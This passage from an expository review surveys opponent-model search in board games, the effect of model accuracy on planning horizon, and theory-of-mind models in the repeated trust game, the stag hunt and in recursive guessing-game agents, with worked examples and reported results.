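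Iida and colleagues defined the possible gain as the value expected under the model minus the minimax value, here 8 − 7 = 1. They defined the risk as the minimax value minus what the subject gets if the opponent plays as minimax assumes, here 7 − 6 = 1. They proposed versions of the search that prioritize increasing the gain, prioritize limiting the risk, or weigh one against the other.

### Models inside models

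Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, generalized the idea in an algorithm called M*. They define a player as an evaluation function plus a model of the opponent. The model is also a player, so it can contain a model of the original player, and so on. The innermost player uses minimax.

If h is the sequence of moves so far, M* calculates its value to the subject, v₀(h), as follows:

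- On the subject's turn, v₀(h) is the highest value of v₀(h + m) for any available move m.
- On the opponent's turn, v₀(h) = v₀(h + r), where r is the reply that the simulated opponent chooses.

To find the opponent's reply r, the program runs the same calculation for the opponent, using the opponent's evaluation function and the opponent's model of the subject. It then values that reply according to the subject's preferences.

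The nested model starts to matter when the subject moves again after the reply. Suppose the opponent can take a pawn or leave it. If it takes the pawn, the subject can recapture or attack the king. The opponent scores a recapture at 3, an attack at 9 and leaving the pawn alone at 5, all from the subject's side.

| Model of the opponent | What the simulated opponent expects after taking the pawn | Predicted reply |
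|---|---|---|
| One level: it assumes the subject judges positions as it does | An attack (9) | Leaves the pawn |
| Two levels: it thinks the subject cares mainly about captured pieces | A recapture (3) | Takes the pawn |

Under the definitions used here, both rows count as second-order theory of mind, because the simulated opponent predicts the subject's next move. The extra level adds a separate record of what the opponent thinks the subject wants. A subject with that record can foresee that the opponent will take the pawn, and then attack. The robots described earlier did not have this record.

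M* gives the subject full knowledge of the opponent's model, while the opponent knows only the levels below its own. It is unclear whether nesting improves play. According to Donkers, Carmel and Markovitch's checkers experiments used only one level.

Modelling the opponent also takes more computation. Ordinary programs skip large parts of the tree because whatever helps one side hurts the other equally. Carmel and Markovitch show that M* cannot do this in general, though it can if the two players' evaluations never differ by more than a known amount. Donkers tested two versions of the search with one level of opponent modelling on random trees. The faster version evaluated two to four times as many positions as ordinary search, which in most cases reduces the search depth by no more than one ply.

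### Allowing for a wrong model

The M*-epsilon variant is for subjects that know the largest possible error, ε, in the scores they attribute to the opponent. If the subject attributes a score of 6, the true score can be anything from 6 − ε to 6 + ε. In the two-ply tree, the opponent's scores for B1 and B2 are 6 and 7. If ε is 0.4, their order cannot change, and the subject still expects 8 from B. If ε is 0.6, the order can change, so the subject has to allow for B2 and plays A. As ε grows, more replies become possible, until the method is the same as minimax.

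*Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*, by Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik, uses several models of the opponent and gives each a probability. Suppose the subject gives 0.7 to the opponent in the table and 0.3 to one that uses the same scores as the subject. B is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, which beats A. If the first probability falls below 0.5, A becomes the better move.

In the tiger problem, the subject tried to work out which of its models was correct. Here the search assumes that the opponent draws a model at random for each move. That suits an inconsistent player, but within a single search, an early reply from the opponent gives no evidence about later ones.

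A planning agent can also learn a model of its opponent from the opponent's past moves. Carmel and Markovitch wrote a program that inferred both how far ahead an opponent searched and how it evaluated positions. After a few examples, the model agreed almost perfectly with the opponent, provided the opponent never changed and the program already had a list that included every board feature the opponent considered.

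### A correct model can still lose games

In the checkers experiments, M* beat minimax when its model of the opponent was correct. The advantage grew with the difference between the two players' search depths or evaluation functions. A wrong model could make it play worse. In othello, Gao and colleagues found an advantage of at most 4%, and Donkers notes that they did not show it was statistically significant.

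Donkers got a very different result in Lines of Action, a game in which each player tries to connect all their pieces. In one tournament, a program with a strong evaluation function played against one with a weaker function. At each search depth, the stronger program played 60 games with ordinary minimax and 60 more with access to the opponent's exact evaluation function.

| Search depth in plies | Net score with minimax | Net score with the opponent's evaluation function |
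|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | +24 | −12 |
| 4 | +18 | −32 |
| 5 | +24 | −32 |

Knowing the opponent's preferences changed the program's net score from +24 (42 points to 18) to −32 (14 to 46).

Donkers attributes this to errors in the subject's own evaluation function. In the two-ply tree, suppose the subject scores B1 at 20 when it is really worth 2. Minimax assumes the opponent will avoid a position so good for the subject, so it still values B at 6 and plays A. Opponent-model search correctly predicts that the opponent will choose B1, so it plays B, expecting 20 but getting 2. The more the subject overestimates a position it expects the opponent to choose, the more strongly opponent-model search favors the move leading to it.

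To avoid this, the subject should never overestimate a position unless the opponent does too. When both overestimate it, the opponent thinks the position is better for the subject than it is, and so tends to steer away from it. Evaluation functions are rarely guaranteed to meet this condition.

A second set of tournaments separated the quality of the prediction from that of the subject's own judgement. Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk argue in *Opponent-Model Search in Bao* that both have to be good. Bao is an East African game in which players sow counters around a board with 32 holes. The thesis reports tournaments between five evaluation functions. When the side called South used a model, it always knew the opponent's function. It applied the model only to the opponent's next reply and used minimax after that. The opponent always searched six plies. The following totals combine all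 five functions.

| South's method | South's own search depth | South's wins in 2,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 6 | 986 |
| Model, predicting with a search one ply too shallow | 6 | 999 |
| Model, predicting with the opponent's real depth | 6 | 1,057 |
| Minimax | 8 | 1,265 |
| Model, predicting with a search one ply too shallow | 8 | 1,197 |
| Model, predicting with the opponent's real depth | 8 | 1,367 |

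At a depth of eight, South won 102 more games with the opponent model than with minimax when the model simulated the opponent's search at the right depth. When the simulated search was one ply too shallow, South won 68 fewer games than with minimax. The model attributed the correct preferences to the opponent in both cases, so a one-ply error in search depth was enough to make it worse than minimax.

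The safest use of the model was to break ties. When South searched six plies and consulted the model only to choose between moves that minimax rated equally, it won 1,074 games, 88 more than with minimax alone. None of these tournaments had a time limit, so the results don't account for the model's extra computation. Donkers concluded that the method was less widely applicable than researchers had expected.

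### How errors build up along a line of play

If the subject predicts each reply correctly with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting n replies in a row is 0.9ⁿ. For five replies, this is about 59%.

Suppose that move B from the two-ply tree now starts a longer line, which is worth 8 if the opponent makes every predicted reply and 6 if it departs from the prediction at any point. Move A is still worth 7.

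| Replies to predict | Chance that all are right | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7.80 |
| 3 | 73% | 7.46 |
| 5 | 59% | 7.18 |
| 7 | 48% | 6.96 |
| 10 | 35% | 6.70 |

With seven replies, B is worse than A. But a subject that treats its predictions as certain will still play B, because it values B at 8 however long the line is.

Errors in predicting the opponent's replies are seldom independent. One wrong assumption about the opponent's preferences can spoil several replies in one line and none in another, so a whole line is more likely to be right than the table suggests. But predictions may be less accurate further down the line, because a program that searches ten plies can simulate the opponent's first reply with a nine-ply search but has only a ply or two left for a reply near the end.

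Donkers tested how far ahead a program should rely on its model of the opponent in a chess endgame with king and queen against king and rook. The program played the losing side, with the rook, and its goal was to delay defeat as long as possible. It had a database with the exact value of every position, so its own evaluations were always correct, and it had access to the opponent's evaluation function. It used the model for 1 to 11 plies and played 20 games at each setting from each of two starting positions.

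From one position, games lasted 37.4 moves on average without the model and between 39.1 and 42.2 with it. From the other, they lasted 40.3 moves without the model, and the model made them significantly shorter at seven of the eleven settings. The two positions were mirror images after each side's first move, so a reliable benefit should have appeared in both. Donkers suspects that a quirk in the opponent's evaluation function caused the difference.

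As the program used the opponent model for more plies, the number of extra moves it predicted it would survive rose almost steadily, but the actual length of the games did not. Searching deeper gave the program more chances to find a line in which the model predicted a mistake, but the opponent did not make mistakes correspondingly more often.

The effect of a wrong model also depends on the search method. *Opponent Modelling in an RTS game* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) compared two planners in a simple real-time strategy game. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree from many sampled continuations, while a rolling-horizon evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters whole sequences of its own moves and keeps the best. An inaccurate opponent model generally still helped the tree search but made the evolutionary planner worse, possibly because a tree can hold different responses to different opponent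 moves, while a fixed sequence suits only the opponent moves the planner expected.

A subject can also use its model for only some of the steps it plans. In bao, South used the model for one reply within a search of six or eight plies. It used minimax for the rest, which assumes the worst reply and so needs no detailed prediction.

### When a shorter horizon does better

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning fewer steps ahead, even with unlimited computation. The paper studies a single agent that has to estimate from data how its actions change the world and what rewards they bring.

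A discount factor γ controls the agent's horizon, or how far ahead it plans. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, so the horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. That is about 2 steps with γ = 0.5 and about 100 with γ = 0.99.

The researchers generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 sequences of ten random actions. The agent estimated a model from each data set and planned with 11 values of γ. The researchers measured how well each plan did in the real problem, always using γ = 0.99 to add up the rewards.

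The best value for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps, and rose as the agent got more data. The true value of 0.99 was not the best choice on average at any of these sizes.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes chance patterns in its data for real ones. A problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If the rewards are known and γ is 0, only the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 policies could be optimal, depending on how actions change the state. A long horizon therefore gives the agent more ways to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in its model.

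They also prove a limit on how much the agent can lose. It holds with probability 1 − δ when the rewards are known:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

R is the largest possible reward, γₑ is the true discount factor, and γ is the one used for planning. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of observations for each action in each state.

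The first term accounts for the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second accounts for the loss from the inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data, but its factor 1/(1 − γ)² rises from 4 at γ = 0.5 to 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The formula explains the direction of the effect but is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the first term alone is 98R, close to the maximum possible loss of 100R.

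In another test, the agent had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times before each move. It planned up to 20 steps ahead in RockSample, a standard test problem. An intermediate depth always earned the most, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. The researchers suggest choosing a horizon by testing plans on held-out data. In their random problems, this came close to the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

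The result applies most directly to a two-agent problem if the other agent follows a fixed rule. The subject can then treat the other agent's replies as part of the environment and estimate them from data. The errors in these experiments came from too few observations or simulated runs, so they shrank as the agent got more. However, an error in the preference the subject attributes to the other agent may not shrink, because the subject may have ruled out the true preference from the start. If the other agent also predicts the subject, its replies can change with the subject's policy, which the one-agent analysis does not cover.

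## The repeated trust game

In the board-game experiments, designers set how far ahead each program searched. People also differ in how far ahead they plan and how many levels deep they reason about other people's thinking, but researchers have to estimate both from behavior. Some have tried to estimate the two separately with the repeated trust game, a ten-round exchange between two players.

In each round, the investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much of it as she likes. If the investor sends a and the trustee returns r, he finishes the round with 20 − a + r and she finishes with 3a − r. Sending everything raises their combined total from 20 units to the maximum of 60, but the investor then depends on the trustee to give some back.

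If both players cared only about money and reasoned perfectly, the investor would never send anything. The trustee would keep everything in the tenth and last round, so the investor would send nothing in that round. The trustee would then have no reason to return anything in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Real investors send about half of their money on average.

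### A concern for fairness

The 2015 model of Hula and colleagues describes each player by a concern for fairness, a level of theory of mind and a planning horizon. To keep the computation manageable, the model limits the investor to sending 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the trustee to returning nothing, a sixth, a third, a half or two-thirds of what she receives.

A player's value for a round is

u = own payoff − α · max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0)

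where α is 0 for a greedy player, 0.4 for a pragmatic one and 1 for a fair-minded one. Suppose the investor sends all 20 units, so the trustee receives 60. These are her values for the round:

| Trustee returns | She has, he has | Greedy | Pragmatic | Fair-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 0 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 50, 10 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | 40, 20 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 | 30, 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
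| 40 | 20, 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Until the payoffs are equal, each unit the trustee returns costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it is worth 2α − 1 to her. She therefore gains from sharing only if α is above 0.5. A pragmatic trustee would still slightly prefer to keep everything.

Players in the model choose an option of value Q with probability proportional to e^(Q/3), so they do not always choose the best one. Under this rule, a trustee who thinks only about the current round keeps all 60 units with probability 96% if she is greedy, 52% if she is pragmatic and almost 0% if she is fair-minded.

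The investor uses these probabilities to learn which type of trustee he faces. He starts with a count of 1 for each type and, after each return, adds the probability that the type would have made it. If the trustee returns half of the 60, he adds 0.93 to the count for fair-minded and 0.00 and 0.07 to the other two, which raises his belief that she is fair-minded from 33% to 48%. A second equal split raises it to 57%. If she then keeps everything, it falls only to 44%, and he still thinks she is most likely fair-minded. An exact Bayesian calculation would have made him about 99% sure by then that she was pragmatic. Under the model's slower rule, which Hula and colleagues adopted from earlier work, a trustee can keep a good reputation after a betrayal.

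### The orders that change behaviour

Only some orders, which Hula and colleagues number one lower, produce distinct behaviour in this game:

| Player | Level in the paper | Order here | How the player reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | 0 | 1 | Assumes that her returns will not affect what the investor does next |
| Investor | 0 | 1 | Learns how fair the trustee is |
| Trustee | 1 | 2 | Knows that the investor is learning about her and can shape what he learns |
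| Investor | 2 | 3 | Knows that the trustee may be shaping what he learns |

The order-1 trustee gains nothing by planning ahead or modelling the investor, so she behaves like an order-0 trustee. An order-2 investor expects an order-1 trustee, so he plays exactly as an order-1 investor does. Researchers can therefore use the game to detect second-order theory of mind in a trustee but not in an investor.

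For the trustee, a long horizon is useful only if she expects her current return to affect later investments.

### Why a greedy trustee might share

Suppose a greedy, order-2 trustee plays three rounds with an investor who follows a simple rule, invented here for illustration. The investor sends 10 in the first round. After that, he sends 5 if the trustee has just kept everything, 10 after one generous return and 20 after two in a row. A generous return is two-thirds of what the trustee received, which leaves her with less than the investor. Researchers call it coaxing when a trustee returns more than an equal split to encourage larger investments.

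The table shows what she keeps in each round and the total she foresees in round 1 with different planning horizons. A horizon of 0 covers only the current round.

| Her plan | Rounds 1, 2, 3 | Horizon 0 | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep everything | 30, 15, 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| One generous return, then keep everything | 10, 30, 15 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| Two generous returns, then keep everything | 10, 10, 60 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

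Her preferences are the same in every column. With a horizon of 0 or 1, she keeps everything immediately. With a horizon of 2, she first gives away two-thirds of her money, because the forecast reaches the round in which she can keep 60. No other combination of these two responses earns her more than 80 in total.

An order-1 trustee with the same horizon of 2 would expect the investor to send 10 every time, whatever she did. She would plan to keep 30 three times, for a total of 90, but would get only 60.

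### Searching ten rounds

Each round of the simplified game has 21 possible outcomes, because the trustee has five responses to each of four investments and no choice if the investor sends nothing. A planning horizon of 2 covers three rounds and 21³ = 9,261 sequences of outcomes, while a horizon of 7 covers eight rounds and about 38 billion. Earlier models of the game had stopped at a horizon of 2.

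Hula and colleagues reached longer horizons by adapting Monte Carlo tree search to the interactive POMDP framework. The program plans a move as follows:

1. It draws a type for the partner at random, in proportion to the player's current beliefs, and treats it as true for one simulated game.
2. It plays forward, favouring moves that have done well in earlier simulations but also trying neglected ones. The simulated partner learns as the game goes on.
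3. When it reaches a sequence of moves it has not seen before, it finishes the simulation with a simple rule, to get a rough estimate of the value.
4. It updates the average value of every move along the path, then starts again with another draw.

With 25,000 simulated games, the first-move probabilities were within about 0.1 of those from a million games, and the calculation took less than two minutes. Players with horizons of 7 and 9 behaved almost identically, so the researchers limited the horizon to 7.

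In the simulations, a pragmatic, order-2 trustee with a horizon of 7 won the trust of an order-1 investor, then exploited him. He believed she was fair-minded until near the end. An order-3 investor with the same horizon remained unsure about her and cut his investments soon after she turned greedy. When both players had a horizon of 2, the trustee exploited the investor too early and built much less trust.

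A higher order of theory of mind did not protect an investor who planned less far ahead than the trustee. A trustee with a horizon of 7 exploited an order-3 investor with a horizon of 2 for almost the whole game. The investor assumed throughout that her horizon was as short as his own, so he expected a deceiver to take the money early and probably mistook her patience for fairness.

The fully greedy trustees did worse than one might expect from the three-round example. They cooperated at first with order-3 greedy investors but then took so much that cooperation usually collapsed before the game ended.

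### What the model can recover from choices

The researchers estimate a person's settings by searching for the combination that makes the person's choices most probable. In a test on 2,025 simulated games with known settings, this procedure recovered the concern for fairness very reliably but slightly overestimated the trustees' order.

The most common estimation error was to assign a planning horizon of 2 to an investor whose true horizon was 7 when he played a trustee with a horizon of 2. Such a trustee was so erratic that the investor gained nothing by planning further ahead, so his choices did not reveal his longer horizon. An estimated horizon therefore depends partly on whom the person played.

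They then fitted the model to games between healthy investors and four groups of trustees. Some of the trustees had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable relationships. The paper gives a total of 195 pairs, though the groups add up to 193.

| Trustees | Pairs | Investors' order, compared with the first group | Investors' horizon, compared with the first group |
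|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and anonymous | 48 | – | – |
| Healthy, met briefly beforehand | 52 | Lower | No significant difference |
| Borderline personality disorder | 55 | Lower | Lower |
| Healthy, matched to the previous group in socio-economic status | 38 | Lower | Lower |

The second group, investors who had met their partner, provides the best evidence here for estimating order of reasoning and planning horizon separately. These investors seemed to reason at a lower order but plan just as far ahead. When the researchers fixed everyone's horizon at 2, this group no longer differed significantly from the anonymous one. The shorter horizons in the last two groups are harder to interpret, because erratic trustees can make a far-sighted investor look short-sighted.

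Using a lower order of theory of mind does not necessarily mean that a person is less able. Hula and colleagues suggest that people may worry less about being deceived by someone they have just met. Wagner and colleagues similarly distinguish between deciding how deeply to model another mind and reasoning correctly at that depth.

The fit was modest. On average, the model gave the choices people made a probability of about 31%, compared with 20% for guessing.

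### A partner who can become irritable

In the 2015 model, a player's concern for fairness never changes. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) reports that this version overestimated investments in trustees with borderline personality disorder by about 30%. It also missed sudden breakdowns in cooperation. In one real game, the investor sent nothing in rounds 4 and 7, each time after the trustee had made a poor return in the previous round. Simulations with the investor's best-fitting settings reproduced these two refusals only 11% and 13.5% of the time.

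The new model adds a second way of playing that takes over when a partner disappoints. An irritated player has no concern for fairness, does not plan ahead and ignores everything learned about the partner. Irritation therefore changes the player's preferences and also how the player makes decisions. The probability of each action a is a mixture:

π(a) = (1 − v) · π_calm(a) + v · π_irritated(a)

The irritation weight v starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 1. It rises by the player's irritability, ζ, when the partner does worse than expected, and falls by the same amount when the partner does better. With ζ = 0.5, two disappointments in a row raise v from 0 to 1, where irritation fully determines the player's choices, and two better-than-expected results then return it to 0.

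Suppose an investor sends 20, and a greedy trustee with a horizon of one round must either return half or keep everything. For illustration, assume the investor would send 20 again after an equal split. If the trustee keeps everything, he would send 15 when calm and nothing when irritated.

| What the trustee expects | Value of keeping everything | Value of returning half |
|---|---|---|
| He stays calm | 60 + 45 = 105 | 30 + 60 = 90 |
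| His irritation weight rises to 0.5 | 60 + 0.5 × 45 = 82.5 | 30 + 60 = 90 |

A trustee who doesn't foresee the investor's irritation keeps everything, while one who does returns half. If she is unsure whether he is irritable, she returns half only if she thinks the probability that he is exceeds two-thirds. The plans differ only because of what she believes about how his preferences and behaviour will change.

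Hula and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated games. In both, the investor's irritability was 0.5, and the researchers forced the trustee to make a poor return in round 2. In the first game, both players knew that partners could be irritable. The investor retaliated in round 3, and the trustee raised her estimate that he was irritable from 50% to 58%. She then returned more than he expected, and cooperation resumed. In the second game, neither player considered irritability. The trustee did not repair the damage in round 3, the investor's irritation weight rose to 1, and investments stayed low. Because the researchers changed both players' awareness at once and each condition is a single game, the games illustrate the mechanism but don't establish the usual size of its effect.

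A player's initial belief largely determines whether they can learn about irritability. A player with the "realistic" setting starts with counts of 0.4 for a partner who is never irritable and 0.1 for each of four irritable types, so a single observation can shift the balance. The "ignorant" setting starts with 400 for the never-irritable type and 0.1 for each of the others. Each observation adds at most 1 to each count, so even after nine rounds the irritable types could have a combined probability of at most about 8%. An ignorant player can in principle discover that their partner is irritable, but not in a game this short.

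The trustee has to infer the investor's irritation from the money the investor sends, without the facial expressions that the Cozmo robots relied on. Players can foresee irritation in others, but even the most irritable player plans as if they themselves will stay calm. The researchers base this assumption on evidence that people predict their own emotional behaviour poorly when they are calm.

### How much the change improved the fit

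The researchers fitted the new model to 93 of the pairs, 55 with a trustee who had borderline personality disorder and 38 with a matched healthy trustee. They also added risk aversion, which lets an investor value money kept more or less than money returned. The table gives their results as the average probability each model assigned to people's choices. The numbers in brackets are scores that penalize extra settings, and lower scores are better.

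| Model | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Without the additions | 27% (27.3) | 32% (24.1) |
| With risk aversion | 38% (21.7) | 39% (21.4) |
| With risk aversion and irritability | 43% (20.1) | 47% (18.5) |

Risk aversion accounts for most of the improvement for investors, but for trustees irritability contributes about as much. In the game with two refusals, the full model reproduced one 43% of the time and the other 53%. However, it uses seven parameters to explain ten choices per person. Tests on simulated games suggest that the parameters can generally be inferred from the choices, but the researchers did not test how well the model predicts new games by the same people.

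The trustees most likely to damage cooperation were those with no concern for fairness and those who ignored irritability. The researchers called both kinds "perilous". Perilous trustees made up 60% of the trustees with borderline personality disorder and 29% of the healthy ones. Once the researchers separated perilous trustees from the rest, average investments and returns no longer differed significantly between the clinical and healthy groups. The researchers defined this category after examining the data, so it needs testing on new players.

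It is also unclear whether the setting measures what people ordinarily call irritability. In a different bargaining game, *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024) found no significant link between self-reported irritability and how often people rejected offers, although people more prone to anger rejected them more often.

### Order and horizon in a larger sample

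In *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* (2021), Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues fitted the same model to 784 investors aged 14 to 25. The investors thought they were playing another person, but the trustee was a program that drew on recorded games. There was almost no correlation between the investors' estimated theory-of-mind order and their estimated planning horizon (Kendall's tau = 0.0003).

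This result would be expected if order and horizon were separate traits, but noisy estimates could also produce it. The paper reports a recovery test only for risk aversion. Risk aversion alone explained 49% of the variation in total investment. Neither order nor horizon was notably related to age, sex, IQ or socio-economic status.

*Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (2018) provides a smaller piece of evidence that the planning horizon reflects something real. Adults who had taken part in an early-childhood programme planned further ahead as investors, according to a version of the model.

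### A stag hunt with an adaptive player

Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, estimated people's theory-of-mind order in a different game, where two hunters move through a maze. Either hunter can catch a rabbit alone for 10 points, but they can catch the stag only together, for 20 points each. *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* (2026), a review of group foraging, also uses the stag to represent a risky option that is worth pursuing only if others join in.

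Six people each played 40 rounds, alternating between a computer partner that usually went for rabbits and one that pursued the stag. Models in which a player infers the partner's order of theory of mind and plays one order above it explained the moves better than models in which the player keeps the same order.

The best model allowed for partners up to order 4 in the numbering used here, and so for play up to order 5, but this is weak evidence that people reason through five nested levels of other minds. The more sophisticated computer partner was itself order 4, so players had no reason to go beyond order 5. In a simpler simulated stag hunt, strategies from order 3 upward were also nearly identical.

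The model does not let the planning horizon vary. It values each position by the payoffs expected over the whole future, so a person who ignored the stag because it was too many moves away could look like a low-order player. Preferences can also make a player look higher-order. Yoshida and colleagues show that, once play has settled, an order-0 player who values the partner's success can behave exactly like a selfish high-order player. In their model, only the selfish player changes strategy in response to the partner, which is why they compared adaptive models with fixed ones.

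### Swapping roles to hold look-ahead constant

A simpler experiment kept the steps of planning the same and changed whose move the participant had to think about. Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012), in *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*, used a game with four cells, A to D. Player 1 decides whether to stop at A or move to B. Player 2 then decides whether to stop at B or move to C, and Player 1 decides whether to stop at C or move to D. Both players see all the payoffs:

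| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gets | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Player 2 gets | – | 2 | 4 | 1 |

If Player 2 ignores Player 1's next move, Player 2 goes from B to C, hoping for 4. If Player 2 predicts that Player 1 will continue to D, Player 2 stops at B, because the payoff of 2 there is better than the 1 at D. Player 1 should therefore stop at A if Player 2 makes this prediction, and move to B if not. Player 2's payoff at A does not affect this reasoning.

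In Hedden and Zhang's original 2002 experiment, participants played as Player 1 and first had to predict their opponent's move at B. Even near the end, many expected the opponent to ignore what the participant would do next. This could be a failure of second-order theory of mind, but it could also mean they did not look three moves ahead.

Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing 28 of those participants with 36 new ones in the role of Player 2. Both groups had to work out the best move at B by considering what would happen at C. Player 2 had to predict the opponent, which is first-order reasoning, while Player 1 had to predict an opponent who was predicting them, which is second-order. If only the number of steps mattered, the two groups should have done equally well.

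Participants in the roles of Player 1 and Player 2 at first mostly ignored the move at C, and both groups improved with practice against an opponent that always took it into account. The groups did not differ significantly in the first eight test games. After that, those in the role of Player 1 gave the deeper answer only about 65% as often as those in the role of Player 2. Both groups were equally good at choosing a move at A that fitted their own prediction.

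The number of steps therefore cannot explain the whole difficulty, although the comparison is weaker because the researchers took the Player 1 data from the earlier experiment instead of assigning people to roles at random. People may also find it easier to think carefully about their own move than about someone else's, whatever the order. Because every game had at most three moves, the experiment could not estimate how far ahead each person could plan.

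An order of theory of mind estimated in one game may not carry over to another. Georganas, Healy and Weber, in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found that people's estimated levels of reasoning were fairly consistent within one family of games, but within a second family, a person's level in one game barely predicted their level in another.

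## Negotiation and guessing games played at different orders

Researchers had to infer each person's order of theory of mind from their choices in the trust game, but in a simulation they can set an agent's order directly and measure how much the agent earns. De Weerd and colleagues at the University of Groningen have done this with one family of agents in guessing games, a bidding game and a negotiation.

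### How an agent weighs its predictions

An order-2 agent's order-0 prediction is a set of probabilities based on the opponent's past moves. Its order-1 and order-2 predictions are each a single move, and the agent stores a confidence between 0 and 1 for each.

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, where both players have mostly played paper, the agent might assign probability 0.7 to his opponent playing paper, 0.2 to rock and 0.1 to scissors. He might also believe that she assigns probability 0.7 to him playing paper, 0.2 to scissors and 0.1 to rock.

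- **Order 0:** Scissors is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to him, more than the other moves, so he would play scissors.
- **Order 1:** Scissors is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to her, so he predicts scissors and would play rock.
- **Order 2:** He assumes she has worked out that he would play scissors at order 0, and that she is 80% confident in this. Rock is then worth 0.7 to her, so he predicts rock and would play paper.

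To combine the predictions, he starts with the order-0 probabilities. For each higher order, he then moves a share of the total probability, equal to his confidence in that order, onto the move it predicts. Suppose his confidence is 0.5 at order 1 and 0.2 at order 2.

| What he expects from her | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From past moves alone | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After adding the order-1 prediction | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
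| After adding the order-2 prediction | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Rock is now his best move, worth 0.44 − 0.28 = 0.16. Suppose she plays rock too. The round is a draw, but only the order-2 prediction was right. He updates each confidence c using his learning speed λ, a number between 0 and 1:

c′ = (1 − λ)·c + λ if the prediction was right

c′ = (1 − λ)·c if it was wrong

With λ = 0.5, his confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at order 1 and rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at order 2. If he had started the round with a confidence of 0.6 at order 2, he would have played paper and won.

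The order-2 confidence rises only when the order-1 prediction was wrong. If both predictions were right, it stays the same, which makes the agent less likely to overestimate his opponent's reasoning. In these games both confidences start at zero, so every agent begins by playing at order 0.

### What each order earns

*Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, describes matches in which each agent played an opponent one order below it. Each match lasted 20 games, and the average score could range from −1 to 1. The agents chose each move with a probability proportional to its chance of winning, so they did not always play the move that looked best.

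The 2013 paper adds Limited Bidding, the game used as an example earlier, in which the five single-use tokens are numbered 1 to 5 and the higher token wins the round. An agent plans to the end of the game, so its planning horizon is up to five rounds, compared with one in rock-paper-scissors. Scores for Limited Bidding in the table are on the same scale from −1 to 1.

| Agent's order | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
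|---|---|---|
| 1, against 0 | Up to 0.9; wins on average if λ is above 0.1 | Wins on average if λ is above 0.08 |
| 2, against 1 | Similar to order 1; wins on average if λ is above 0.15 | Scores 0.13 less than order 1 did; wins on average if λ is above 0.12 |
| 3, against 2 | Never reaches 0.3 | Above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
| 4, against 3 | The faster learner wins | No advantage |

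Higher orders of theory of mind bring diminishing returns in both games, although the games have different horizons. The games also differ in other ways, and nobody varied the horizon within either one, so comparing them does not show how horizon and order interact.

Theory of mind helps more when the opponent's best move is easier to predict. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each of five moves beats two others, so an agent that correctly works out what its opponent expects may still not know which of two equally good replies the opponent will choose. The best score for an order-1 agent was 0.3 in this game, compared with 0.9 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. When each of five moves had a single best reply, order-1 and order-2 agents did about as well as in the ordinary game, so the larger number of moves did not cause the drop.

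### Recovering from a wrong start

Misjudging the other agent's order by one caused collisions at the vending machines, but in these games the agent can fall back on a lower-order prediction. In the 2013 simulations, agents did about as well against opponents two or more orders below them as against opponents one order below.

The update rule gives an estimate of how long recovery takes, which De Weerd and colleagues do not report. Each wrong prediction multiplies the confidence by 1 − λ. If every prediction is wrong, an agent with a confidence of 0.9 needs four games to bring it below 0.1 when λ = 0.5, and 21 games when λ = 0.1. Building confidence from zero to above 0.9 takes four correct predictions when λ = 0.5, and 22 when λ = 0.1. A slow learner may therefore finish a 20-game match before its confidence in the right prediction exceeds 0.9.

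An agent also assumes that its opponent learns at the same speed as it does, and it never revises this assumption. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, being wrong about this did little harm to the agent's performance. In Limited Bidding, an order-1 agent did best when the two speeds matched, but it still usually won when they differed.

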